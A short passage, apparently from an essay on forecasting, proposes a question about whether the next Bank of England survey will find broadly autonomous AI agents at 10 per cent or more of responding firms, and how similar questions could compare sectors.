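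A question based on an existing survey would take less work to resolve. Forecasters could estimate the chance that the next edition of the Bank of England survey will find broadly autonomous agents at 10 per cent or more of the firms that answer in full. The last three editions came out in 2022, 2024 and 2026, so the answer might arrive in late 2028. The answer would cover only one sector and rely on firms' descriptions of themselves. Similar questions about software companies, hospitals and advertisers would allow a rough comparison between sectors if official surveys there used the same definition of autonomy.
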